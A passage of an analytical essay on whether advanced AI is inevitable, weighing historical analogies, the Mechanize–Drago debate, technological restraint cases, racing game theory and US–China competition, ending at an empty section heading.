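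None of these claims follows from a weaker one. Physics allows a tunnel under the Bering Strait, between Alaska and Siberia, but perhaps nobody will ever dig it. Someone who expects a tunnel eventually may still doubt that trains will run through it by 2050. And a wedding next Saturday may be almost certain, but it still depends on a decision, because either partner could call it off.

Whether a decision could affect the arrival of advanced AI depends on who makes it. If one engineer resigns from an AI company, the company hires another and loses perhaps a few weeks. If the whole company stops, its rivals carry on. If the American and Chinese governments both limited the largest data centres, the effect could be far greater. It is consistent to believe that the engineer's choice changes almost nothing and that the two governments could delay advanced AI by decades.

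### Why "eventually" is easier to defend than a date

Suppose that in every year in which nobody has yet built advanced AI, there is the same chance p that someone will. Then:

chance that someone builds it within n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that the event doesn't happen in a single year, and raising this to the power n gives the chance that it doesn't happen in n years. The average wait is 1 ÷ p years.

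| Chance each year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% | 5 years |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 20 years |
| 2.5% | 22% | 92% | 40 years |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 100 years |

Someone who believes the 20% yearly figure and someone who believes the 5% figure can both call advanced AI practically certain this century, though they disagree greatly about the next ten years. The table also shows how much a decision could matter even if the outcome were nearly certain. A policy that cut the yearly chance from 5% to 2.5% would barely change the figure for the century but would add twenty years to the average wait.

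In *On Inevitability* (2026), the programmer Fernando Borretti argues that the word "inevitable" misleads people because it sets no time limit, and almost anything will happen given enough time. Even human extinction is inevitable in this sense, if only because of thermodynamics. He writes that people infer that if something will happen one day, they might as well do it now, which is like reasoning that since I will die someday, I may as well die today. He suggests saying "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. If someone says AGI is 5-inevitable, others can check the claim in five years.

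The best-known argument that advanced AI will eventually be built rests on the technological completion conjecture, from Nick Bostrom's 2009 essay "The Future of Humanity". The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom uses "basic capability" to mean something general, like crossing an ocean in a few hours, and not a particular aircraft. The conjecture is plausible because there are usually several ways to get a capability, and each generation can try again where the last one failed or lost interest.

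The conjecture doesn't include a date, and it depends on the work continuing. In the same essay, according to Fisher and Severini, Bostrom said that a "posthuman" future depends on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both likely but not guaranteed. A society could also keep doing science while permanently closing off one branch. If that ever happened with an important capability, the conjecture would be false.

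The formula has the same weakness, because it assumes the yearly chance never changes. If the chance were 5% in the first year and then halved every year, perhaps because countries kept strengthening a treaty, the chance that anyone would ever build advanced AI would be just under 10%. If computing power kept getting cheaper and nobody controlled it, the yearly chance would rise.

### Inventions that several people made at once

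Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that advanced AI is inevitable. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which reaches the bottom whatever barriers people put in its way. Luke Drago answers them point by point in *Technocalvinism*, a title that refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born which of them will be saved. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that acts for individual people and is meant to keep them economically useful.

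Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that people made independently at nearly the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered how to extract aluminium by running a current through its oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both went to the patent office with almost identical telephone designs. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were normal in science and that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation.

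AI seems to fit this pattern. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model as good as GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

These cases are good evidence that no single inventor matters very much. If Bell had died as a boy, people would still have had telephones. But nobody was trying to prevent the telephone, so we can't learn from its history what happens when people do try. The list also omits ideas that nobody ever had and ideas that their only discoverer kept secret, because neither kind leaves a record.

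Drago argues that people choose which technological steps to take first, although he isn't surprised when clever people looking at the same new technology see the same next step. He says the AI industry grew out of choices that made little commercial sense at the time. Google published the design behind modern language models when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. It later released ChatGPT, although most people at the company didn't expect it to succeed. Drago concludes that these choices brought general intelligence decades closer.

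As support, he says that experts' estimates of the time left until AGI have shrunk tenfold since 2020. But shorter estimates don't show that these choices caused the change, and there is reason to think their effect was smaller. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, points out that the basic method for training neural networks existed long before it became useful, because computing was too expensive. Once computing became cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, somebody was likely to find the remaining ideas. On this account, different choices by Google and OpenAI might have delayed present systems by a few years, which matters a good deal to a forecast for 2030 but hardly affects whether AI arrives eventually.

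### Whether separate societies end up with the same technology

Barnett and colleagues next compare the Aztecs with the Spanish who arrived in 1519. The two societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids, used currency and the concept of zero, and had monarchs, nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Similarly, vertebrates and octopuses evolved eyes separately, and both kinds of eye have a lens, an iris and a retina. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses.

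The wheel is an awkward example in their list of technologies that separate civilizations developed. As Drago points out, people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built a straight stone road over sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that the Aztecs could have used handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs. He also notes that the Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody matched it for well over a thousand years. Similarly, people lost the knowledge of Roman concrete for almost two millennia. Many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states.

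Perhaps steep or wet ground made handcarts less useful than Drago supposes. In that case the Aztecs did without carts because they weren't worth building, rather than by choice. Either way, the same technologies did not appear in the same order. One could answer that the delay didn't matter, since Mexico City has wheels today. Drago thinks this answer makes the theory impossible to test, because any missing technology might still turn up later. He adds that Mexico got its carts from people who already had them, which shows that inventions spread, not that every society would have made them.

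This has little bearing on advanced AI, because there are no longer separate civilizations that could each invent it. Researchers in California and Beijing read the same papers. The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, which began in 1519, is more relevant. The Spanish had ocean-going ships, steel and guns.

### Why attempts to hold technology back often fail

Drago uses renewable energy as an example of people choosing which technologies to develop. For a long time, solar and wind power couldn't compete with coal. But people had seen the harm coal did and feared climate change, so governments subsidized solar and wind, and the cost fell as manufacturers built more.

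Barnett and colleagues would count this as an easy case. They accept that people can restrict a technology when a substitute does nearly the same job at a similar price, and they explain the decline of nuclear power in the United States this way. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because they had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts at control. They also cite three other failures. Catholic rulers tried to control the printing press but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the software spread around the world within five years.

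Drago says that Barnett and colleagues have narrowed their claim. They began by arguing that inventions follow almost automatically once the conditions are right, and now argue this only for technologies that give a decisive advantage. He also suspects them of circular reasoning. If people successfully hold a technology back, Barnett and colleagues can say that it wasn't decisive. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance how large an advantage counts as decisive, which they don't.

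In all three older cases, the technology already existed and was fairly easy to copy. A printer needed a press and some type, and anyone with a computer could copy encryption software. Nobody could build the first advanced AI in a back room, but if someone stole or published the finished model, it could spread almost as easily as the encryption software did. Restraint would therefore be much more likely to work before the first system existed than afterwards.

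Barnett and colleagues also concede more than their title suggests. They write that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, though not give it up altogether, and that the real choice is whether to hasten the automation of work or leave that to others. If people can hasten it, they can presumably also slow it down. So even if the essay were entirely right, it would support the claim that advanced AI will come eventually, but not that people can't change when it comes.

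### Competition

Dafoe's explanation of why restraint fails doesn't require history to have a fixed course. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he describes an old debate among scholars of technology. From the 1960s to the 1980s, some of them wrote about technology as a force with a will of its own. A later generation studied particular inventions closely, found people arguing and making choices throughout their development, and dismissed the earlier view as "technological determinism". Dafoe thinks this close focus made them miss the large patterns.

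On his account, a new technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Most groups can ignore the technology until one group adopts it and gains an advantage in war or trade. The others then have to adopt it too or lose land, customers or people. Eventually, nearly all the groups left have it, even if most of them never wanted it. In 1853, for example, the American commodore Matthew Perry brought steam warships into Tokyo Bay and forced Japan, which had limited its own technology for centuries, to open its ports. Fifteen years later, Japan had a new government that was hurrying to catch up.

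Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* similarly argues that state leaders in general do more to speed up the adoption of technology when competition between states is stronger, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. Most states rely on technology from abroad, so the argument mainly concerns how existing technology spreads. It applies less to whether rival powers would all go ahead with a new technology that each of them feared.

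How strongly competition pushes rivals to build advanced AI depends on how dangerous they think it is. Suppose a government gives its present situation a value of 0, being the only country with advanced AI a value of 100, and losing control of that AI a value of −1,000. If it puts the chance of losing control at 5%, building the AI has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so it goes ahead. At 10%, the expected value is −10, and the government would hold back as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. If it expected the rival to build the AI anyway, holding back would leave it exposed to the same danger and weaker than its rival.

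Borretti relies on this reasoning when people tell him that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. If Americans can understand that it would be a catastrophe, he writes, so can the Chinese, and both have an interest in avoiding it. He may be right about their interests, but the two governments could still disagree about whether the risk is high enough to justify holding back. Each would also need a way to check that the other was keeping its word. Dafoe's mechanism is therefore strongest where rivals think the danger is small or can't observe each other.

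### Whether replacing people beats assisting them

The last part of the Mechanize argument is that AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that helps them. Barnett and colleagues compare giving a human cleaner better tools with using a robot that needs no human. However good the tools are, someone has to be in each room to use them, but a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of nearly every job, so countries that refuse AI that replaces workers will fall far behind.

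Drago disagrees. He thinks AI that assists people could bring similar benefits, and that people can influence which kind improves faster. There are many more individuals who want to stay employable than firms that want to automate their staff, so companies that sell tools to individuals could get more feedback and improve those tools faster. Very capable single-purpose AI, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might do much of what people want from a general system. Drago also thinks researchers are scarce enough to choose what they build, and mentions that one reportedly turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta.

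Some of Drago's evidence is already out of date. He argued in 2025 that tools for assisting people were more useful than agents, which one well-known researcher had called "slop". By July 2026 the best agent's pass rate on a test of freelance projects was about six times what it had been when the test launched in 2025. Researchers will also have less leverage if AI takes over more of the research, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest it might. Drago admits he can't guarantee that his approach will work, and he fairly notes that Barnett and colleagues can't guarantee theirs either. But they have the easier task, because firms already want to cut their wage bills.

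The room-cleaning example leaves out that people may prefer a human for some jobs, such as teacher or judge, even if a machine is better at the work. Such preferences would affect how many jobs advanced AI takes, but not whether anyone builds it.

### How few companies could do it

Borretti thinks the structure of the industry is good evidence that advanced AI is not inevitable. He writes that there are in effect two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and that each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. The few people able to make those advances move between the same employers, which all use much the same methods. Only the United States and China are in the race. By contrast, if a lone genius could build a superintelligence on a laptop, nobody could prevent it.

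Two is probably too low a count, since it leaves out Google DeepMind and, if China is in the race, Chinese companies. But even ten companies would be a small number for governments to regulate, and all of them need advanced chips and enormous amounts of electricity. Having so few participants in so few places makes AI development unusually easy to interfere with. Borretti also says that the companies have little political power to resist regulation, which is harder to believe of firms that can spend so much on chips and electricity.

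The number of organizations that could build advanced AI may not stay small. If the cost of reaching a given level of AI halved every year, a system that cost $100 billion in one year would cost about $100 million ten years later, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. To have the same effect, a limit on the largest projects would then have to become stricter every year or apply to chips. Governments may therefore be able to stop advanced AI for the next ten years but not for the next fifty.

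### How such predictions go wrong

Confident predictions have both overestimated and underestimated technological change. Henry Adams expected progress to become almost infinitely fast by 2025. Fisher and Severini also describe an underestimate by the forecaster Theodore Modis, who believed that growth in a competitive world normally follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then leveling off. In 2005 he predicted that the share of people using the internet would settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had called his forecast notional and recognized that new data could change the curve.

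Early on, an exponential curve and an S-curve look almost the same, so past data can't show which one a technology follows. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects people to merge with machines in the 2040s, accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over and keeps overall progress exponential. He and Modis have disagreed for years about when progress will level off.

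Fisher and Severini conclude that someone who is certain of transformative AI has to be certain of three things: that intelligence without a biological body is possible and people could recognize it, that history will go on working in the long run as it has so far, and that progress will remain exponential. Someone who was 95% sure of each, and thought them unrelated, would be only 86% sure of all three. Requiring exponential progress is reasonable for claims about the next few years, but it seems too strict for the claim that advanced AI will come eventually, since slow progress would get there too. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study which found that research productivity had been halving about every 13 years, so progress could slow unless AI makes up for this.

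They also think that believing AGI is coming can help bring it about. If enough powerful companies and governments believe it, each will race to be first, and AGI may arrive because they raced. The prediction would then be correct, but AGI would not have been inevitable, since the same people could have believed something else.

### When people have held back

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" that people fairly often hold back valuable technologies. AI Impacts has since studied "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people had strong reasons to use but mostly didn't.

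Nuclear power is one of its cases. No American company began building a reactor between the late 1970s and 2013, after costs rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly and the accident at Three Mile Island frightened the public. Americans gave up a great deal of electricity that would have caused less air pollution than coal. Older reactors still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, and China has built dozens of new ones, so Borretti exaggerates in calling nuclear power "effectively illegal everywhere".

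AI Impacts also studied challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. Such trials might have tested Covid vaccines faster than waiting for people to catch the disease. Doubts about the ethics and the risk to volunteers delayed them. The first Covid challenge trial began in Britain in March 2021, when several countries were already using vaccines tested in the ordinary way. Nobody knows how much time earlier trials would have saved, but that winter Covid was killing more than 10,000 people a day. The delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always seize a large and immediate benefit.

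In 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different species. Laboratories complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California drew up safety rules and the work resumed. The pause lasted less than a year and probably required little sacrifice.

Restraint has lasted longer for human germline editing, which changes the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm so that any children inherit the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. More than 70 countries prohibit the practice, because mistakes could harm the children and pass to their descendants. Most couples who carry a serious inherited disease can have their embryos screened instead, so they lose less from the ban than it may seem. Since 2025 several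 start-ups have raised money for research on editing embryos, so the restraint may not last.

Mirror life is an example of scientists turning back before anyone had succeeded. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and biologists had begun to work towards bacteria made of the mirror-image forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked on this themselves, warned that immune systems might not recognize such bacteria and that they could kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. They said that nobody should make them. This meant giving up a possible way to produce long-lasting drugs, although chemists can make many mirror-image molecules without living cells. The example is encouraging because the scientists acted on a theoretical argument about something that did not exist. But the warning is less than two years old, and they thought that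 mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, so nobody has yet had to stop when close to making one.

Barnett and colleagues respond to cases like these by discussing human cloning, which people have avoided since it became feasible about a generation ago. They argue that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country any competitive advantage. Germline editing is similar, since an edited child takes twenty years to grow up. Countries that want an advantage over their rivals soon have little reason to pursue either.

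That answer doesn't work for nuclear weapons, which give an advantage at once. Sweden began research on them in 1945, and in the 1950s its supreme commander wanted them as a defence against the Soviet Union. Sweden gave up the idea in the 1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. A bomb would have taken money from its ordinary forces, many members of the ruling Social Democratic party objected, and Swedish leaders expected some American protection. The Swiss government declared in 1958 that its army should in principle have nuclear weapons, and voters refused to ban them in 1962. But the costs were high and Switzerland had little uranium. It signed the treaty in 1969 and closed its last planning committee in 1988. Both countries have remained rich and independent without the bomb.

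Restraint by others did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Countries can also secretly break promises that nobody can check. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

| Technology | Military value | Cost | Ease of detection | Possible producers |
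|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Probably very high | Hundreds of billions of dollars at the frontier | Easy to find the data centres, hard to see what they are doing | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | High for a small country | Fairly easy, from fuel plants and tests | Industrial countries |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain, since they can infect the user's own side | Fairly low | Hard | Many countries |
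| Germline editing | Very low | Low | Hard until someone announces a birth | Many laboratories and clinics |
| Mirror bacteria | Low, since they would endanger everyone | Unknown | Hard | A few specialized laboratories |
| Nuclear power | Low | Billions of dollars per reactor | Very easy | A few large builders |

Advanced AI resembles the technologies that have been successfully restrained in that it has few producers, costs a lot and needs large equipment. But countries and companies stand to gain far more from it than from most of those technologies. Nuclear weapons are the closest match, and the record on them is mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but today nine do. People who fear that any advanced AI could escape control would consider a similar result a failure, since one uncontrolled system might be enough to cause the harm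 they fear, so they need an agreement that stops the first builder. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is a precedent, since countries agreed to it before any army had used them on a large scale, but armies had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier.

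## If advanced AI were inevitable, what would follow?

People who believe that someone will inevitably build advanced AI still disagree about what to do, and one person can seem to draw opposite conclusions within a year. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage that was "both turbulent and inevitable" (reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked the whole industry to slow down.

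Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, it can still be undecided when it comes, who builds it, how safe it is and who controls it. Similarly, the founder of a company will certainly leave it one day, if only by dying, but that doesn't tell her staff when she will go, who will take over, whether the handover will be orderly or who will own the company afterwards. Anyone who goes from "it will come" to "so we should do this" has assumed an answer to at least one of these questions about AI.

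### Four conclusions from one premise

Executives tend to reason, as Borretti describes in *On Inevitability*, that advanced AI is coming soon whatever happens, so they have to build it first and do it right. Their conclusion also depends on a careful company lowering the danger by joining the race. Suppose a careful company's system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and its careless rival's system 20%. The risk is 20% if the careful company stays out, but falls to an average of 15% if it joins and has an even chance of winning.

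But a second competitor gives both companies a reason to hurry. If hurrying raised each company's risk by half, to 15% and 30%, the average would be 22.5%, and the careful company would have made things worse by joining. If hurrying raised the risks by a third, joining would leave the overall risk unchanged. Amodei (2026) acknowledged this tension in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

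His main evidence for the pull comes from hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, agrees that this happens but replies that Anthropic also pulls its rivals towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. The conclusion depends on which effect is larger, and neither man measures them.

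A second group concludes that all effort should go into making advanced AI safe. They assume that people can solve this problem before advanced AI arrives but can't delay its arrival. Borretti asks what they would do if it could not be made safe. He thinks most would keep looking for a way, which is rational if the only alternative is certain death, and would never consider preventing it from being built. This is a fair criticism of people who treat the date as fixed. Someone who believes only that advanced AI will come eventually can work on safety and also support a delay to allow more time for that work.

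Others want to prepare society. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* says everyone knows an international pause "will never happen", and its author has chosen to work on AI that could strengthen democracy. This assumes that institutions built before advanced AI arrives will still restrain governments and companies afterwards, which Borretti denies. The usual plan for mass unemployment is to tax the AI economy and pay everyone an income, but he argues that a government that no longer needed workers would have little reason to keep paying. He doesn't think laws would change that, and he calls the problem insoluble.

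That goes too far, since governments pay pensions to people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. But the comparison is only mildly reassuring, because pensioners live among workers who expect pensions too and can strike for them. This difference suggests that anyone who wants guaranteed support should secure it while people still have the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

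Finally, inevitability wouldn't by itself make worrying pointless. Someone would also have to show that nothing people do affects how AI's arrival goes, which is a much bigger claim than that it will arrive. Cicero recorded an ancient version of this reasoning, the "idle argument": if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there's no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that you might be fated to recover because you call the doctor.

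Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, made a narrower case in November 2026. He argued that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen, and halving the pace of AI progress would only move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks people could enjoy the extra years with their loved ones, but safety researchers couldn't make much use of them because an explosion would immediately outpace their work. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from present models about what goes wrong. They disagree about whether those lessons would still apply after a sudden leap in capability, and knowing that the leap is inevitable wouldn't help answer that question.

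A delay of a few years may also be worth more than Smith allows. If the explosion would kill everyone, postponing it by five years would give eight billion people 40 billion more years of life. If it would instead cure most diseases, the same delay would lead to many preventable deaths, since about 60 million people die each year. The value of a delay depends mostly on what we expect advanced AI to do.

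### "If I don't, someone else will"

The executives' argument has a personal version much older than AI. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, defended arms sales by saying that if Britain stopped, someone else would supply the same arms. The philosopher Jonathan Glover had examined this kind of excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), which is still the usual starting point. One of his cases is a scientist asked to work on weapons. Glover observed that most people don't take the excuse very seriously in such cases, but that it is very hard to dispute if we judge decisions only by the difference they make to what happens.

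Glover separated this excuse from similar ones, such as the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. To answer that one, he imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. The villagers go just as hungry, though no bandit has taken enough from any villager for that villager to notice. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Derek Parfit later argued in *Reasons and Persons* that dividing the harm this way was a mistake, and that an act can be wrong simply because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

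Neither answer deals fully with replacement. If one bandit stays at home, the villagers keep a hundred beans if nobody takes his place, but none if another bandit does. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, which uses the Blair example, argues that even moral theories concerned only with consequences can't justify the excuse. That conclusion is hasty, because such theories usually compare what happens if someone acts with what happens if he doesn't, and here the two may be equally bad.

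The philosopher Bernard Williams criticized theories that judge actions only by their consequences. In an example he published in 1973, a chemist called George opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it, so these theories tell him to accept. Williams objected that they treat George's deepest convictions as just one more item to add up. People who agree with Williams can refuse to work on advanced AI even if refusing won't delay it.

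Anyone who judges a refusal by its consequences has to count all of them, including its effects on other people. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence help to weaken social pressure and make people less reverent toward the views of the powerful.

An AI researcher who refuses to help build advanced AI has a tiny direct effect. Suppose a thousand equally good researchers would together bring it forward by three years. Each accounts for about a day. If one resigns and her employer hires someone 80% as good, she delays it by about five hours. But the indirect effect could be much bigger. Alberto credits Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation with bringing fears about AI into the mainstream in September 2026, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He may be giving Coxon too much credit, because the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed people, and most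 resignations go unnoticed. A researcher who stays can also influence colleagues, though she should consider how often she has actually done so.

The excuse "if I don't, someone else will" is much weaker for a whole company than for one employee, who can be replaced. If a leading AI company stopped, its rivals would need some months to reach the point it had reached. Those months may be of little use if nobody does anything with them, but they could be very useful if a government needs them to finish setting up an inspectorate, or safety researchers need them to understand a fault.

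### When racing pays and when it doesn't

Companies and governments also have to consider how their rivals will respond. A simple game shows how much their choices depend on what each side thinks it would gain by winning. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
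| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back.

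Now suppose the winner also has to live with a system it might not control, so that racing alone pays only 2. If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. If B races, A still does better by racing. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the countries reach depends on trust. If p is the probability that B holds back, and T is what A gets from racing alone:

value of holding back = 3p

value of racing = T × p + 1 × (1 − p)

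Holding back is better when p is greater than 1 ÷ (4 − T). If T is 2, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the danger to the winner seems worse, so that T is 1, a probability above 33% is enough. If T is 3 or more, holding back is never the better choice, however much A trusts B. A country that learns the danger to itself is greater than it thought therefore needs less trust in its rival to hold back.

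Real countries also choose more than once, which can make restraint the better choice even in the first game. Suppose each country holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A country that races first gets 4 in that round and 1 in each later round, instead of 3 every round. If q is the chance that there will be another round, holding back has the higher expected total when q is above one third.

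The calculation assumes that the victim finds out in time and can still respond. If racing for one round while others held back gave a country a permanent lead, as some people expect an intelligence explosion would, the others could not punish it later. Belief in an explosion therefore makes restraint harder among people who think the winner would control the result, and easier among those who think nobody would.

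### Which game the United States and China are in

We can't tell which game two countries are playing just by watching them race, since countries that don't trust each other race in both. Their statements are slightly better evidence. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins", which is how someone who saw a payoff of 4 for racing alone would talk. He also reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

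Amodei hadn't quite offered joint restraint, so the Chinese response doesn't show that China would reject it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he wanted a slowdown that kept China from overtaking, with limits on its access to advanced chips and on its use of American models to train its own. A country that agreed to stay behind would get less than the 3 in the table. Both leaders also had reasons to sound tougher in public than they were in private.

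We could learn more from how each government reacts to restraint by the other. If one of them sped up whenever the other slowed down, or refused inspections even when they would be mutual, that would suggest the first game. If it limited its own developers without being asked, or offered to open its data centres in exchange for access to the other side's, that would suggest the second. Amodei welcomed one small step of this sort, an agreement in September on a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline commits a government to so little that it might want one in either game.

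The United States could test China's reaction by slowing down a little. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, estimates that this would set the United States back less than people think. It puts Chinese AI six to seven months behind American AI, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow so closely. Chinese companies save effort by using methods that American companies have already shown to work and by training their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation.

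If American companies waited another six months before releasing each new model to the public, Chinese companies would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change. Limiting the computing power that American companies use for research would shrink their lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that it would eliminate it. If this is right, 0 is too low a payoff for holding back alone. If that payoff were 1.5 instead and T were 2, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

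Lifland (2026) proposes a bolder test in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants AI companies to stop research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious. America would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China proved determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so no country can do it alone. ChinaTalk's estimate is consistent with this, because even a gap of 14 months is much shorter than many years, but it does suggest that America's lead is large enough for it to move first.

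### Whether the belief makes itself true

Some critics argue that advanced AI is coming largely because powerful people keep saying it is. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". He argues that investors fund artificial general intelligence because it seems near, researchers join the companies that seem to be building the future, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI then lack money and staff, so in his view the prediction comes true because it attracted the resources.

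O'Sullivan also notes that since the middle of the twentieth century, people have repeatedly promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. He thinks this date is convenient because it is near enough to justify huge investments but far enough away that nobody will be held accountable if it is wrong. This pattern fits older forecasts better than recent ones. Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so they will soon be embarrassed if they are wrong.

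In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) examines how two essays from autumn 2024 make advanced AI seem inevitable. One is Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age", of about 1,000 words, and the other is Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", of about 10,000. Altman presents the Intelligence Age as the next in a series after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages. He sums up decades of disputed research and investment with the words "deep learning worked", which leaves out the decisions people made. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, but he also predicts a doubling of the human lifespan. Neither essay mentions competitors or revenue, though both describe a future that seems to need companies like theirs. Because the two rivals have such different styles, Barkett thinks something about their position encouraged them to write such similar essays.

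That is a lot to conclude from two essays. Barkett accepts that imitation or market pressure may explain part of the similarity, and that he has no evidence about whether readers were persuaded. He also doesn't compare the executives with people who had no commercial interest in AI. An academic writing about the benefits of advanced AI would probably also assume it would arrive, since otherwise there would be no benefits to describe. Amodei comes closest to claiming inevitability in a passage about democracy and the rule of law, which he says humanity was already moving toward, "if not inevitably" then as a tendency.

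O'Sullivan's mechanism is more convincing, but it has limits. Fear alone can cause a bank run, whereas the belief that a machine will think can lead people to fund it but can't make it work. From 1982 the Japanese government spent ten years and a great deal of money on "fifth generation" computers that were supposed to reason, and didn't get what it had hoped for. Belief probably explains much of the speed of AI progress since 2022, but less of why the methods worked. If O'Sullivan is right, though, the strongest inevitability claim is false.

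Smith is also right that the belief that AGI is inevitable suits the companies. When their leaders say nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". This is a good reason to give their testimony less weight, because if an executive would call AGI inevitable whether or not it was, his saying so is not evidence that it is. But the companies' interest in the claim doesn't show that it is false, and people with no AI company have made it too. Smith quotes the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that even if every government were terrified of superhuman machines, competition would keep them moving towards the goal.

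### What companies and governments did in 2026

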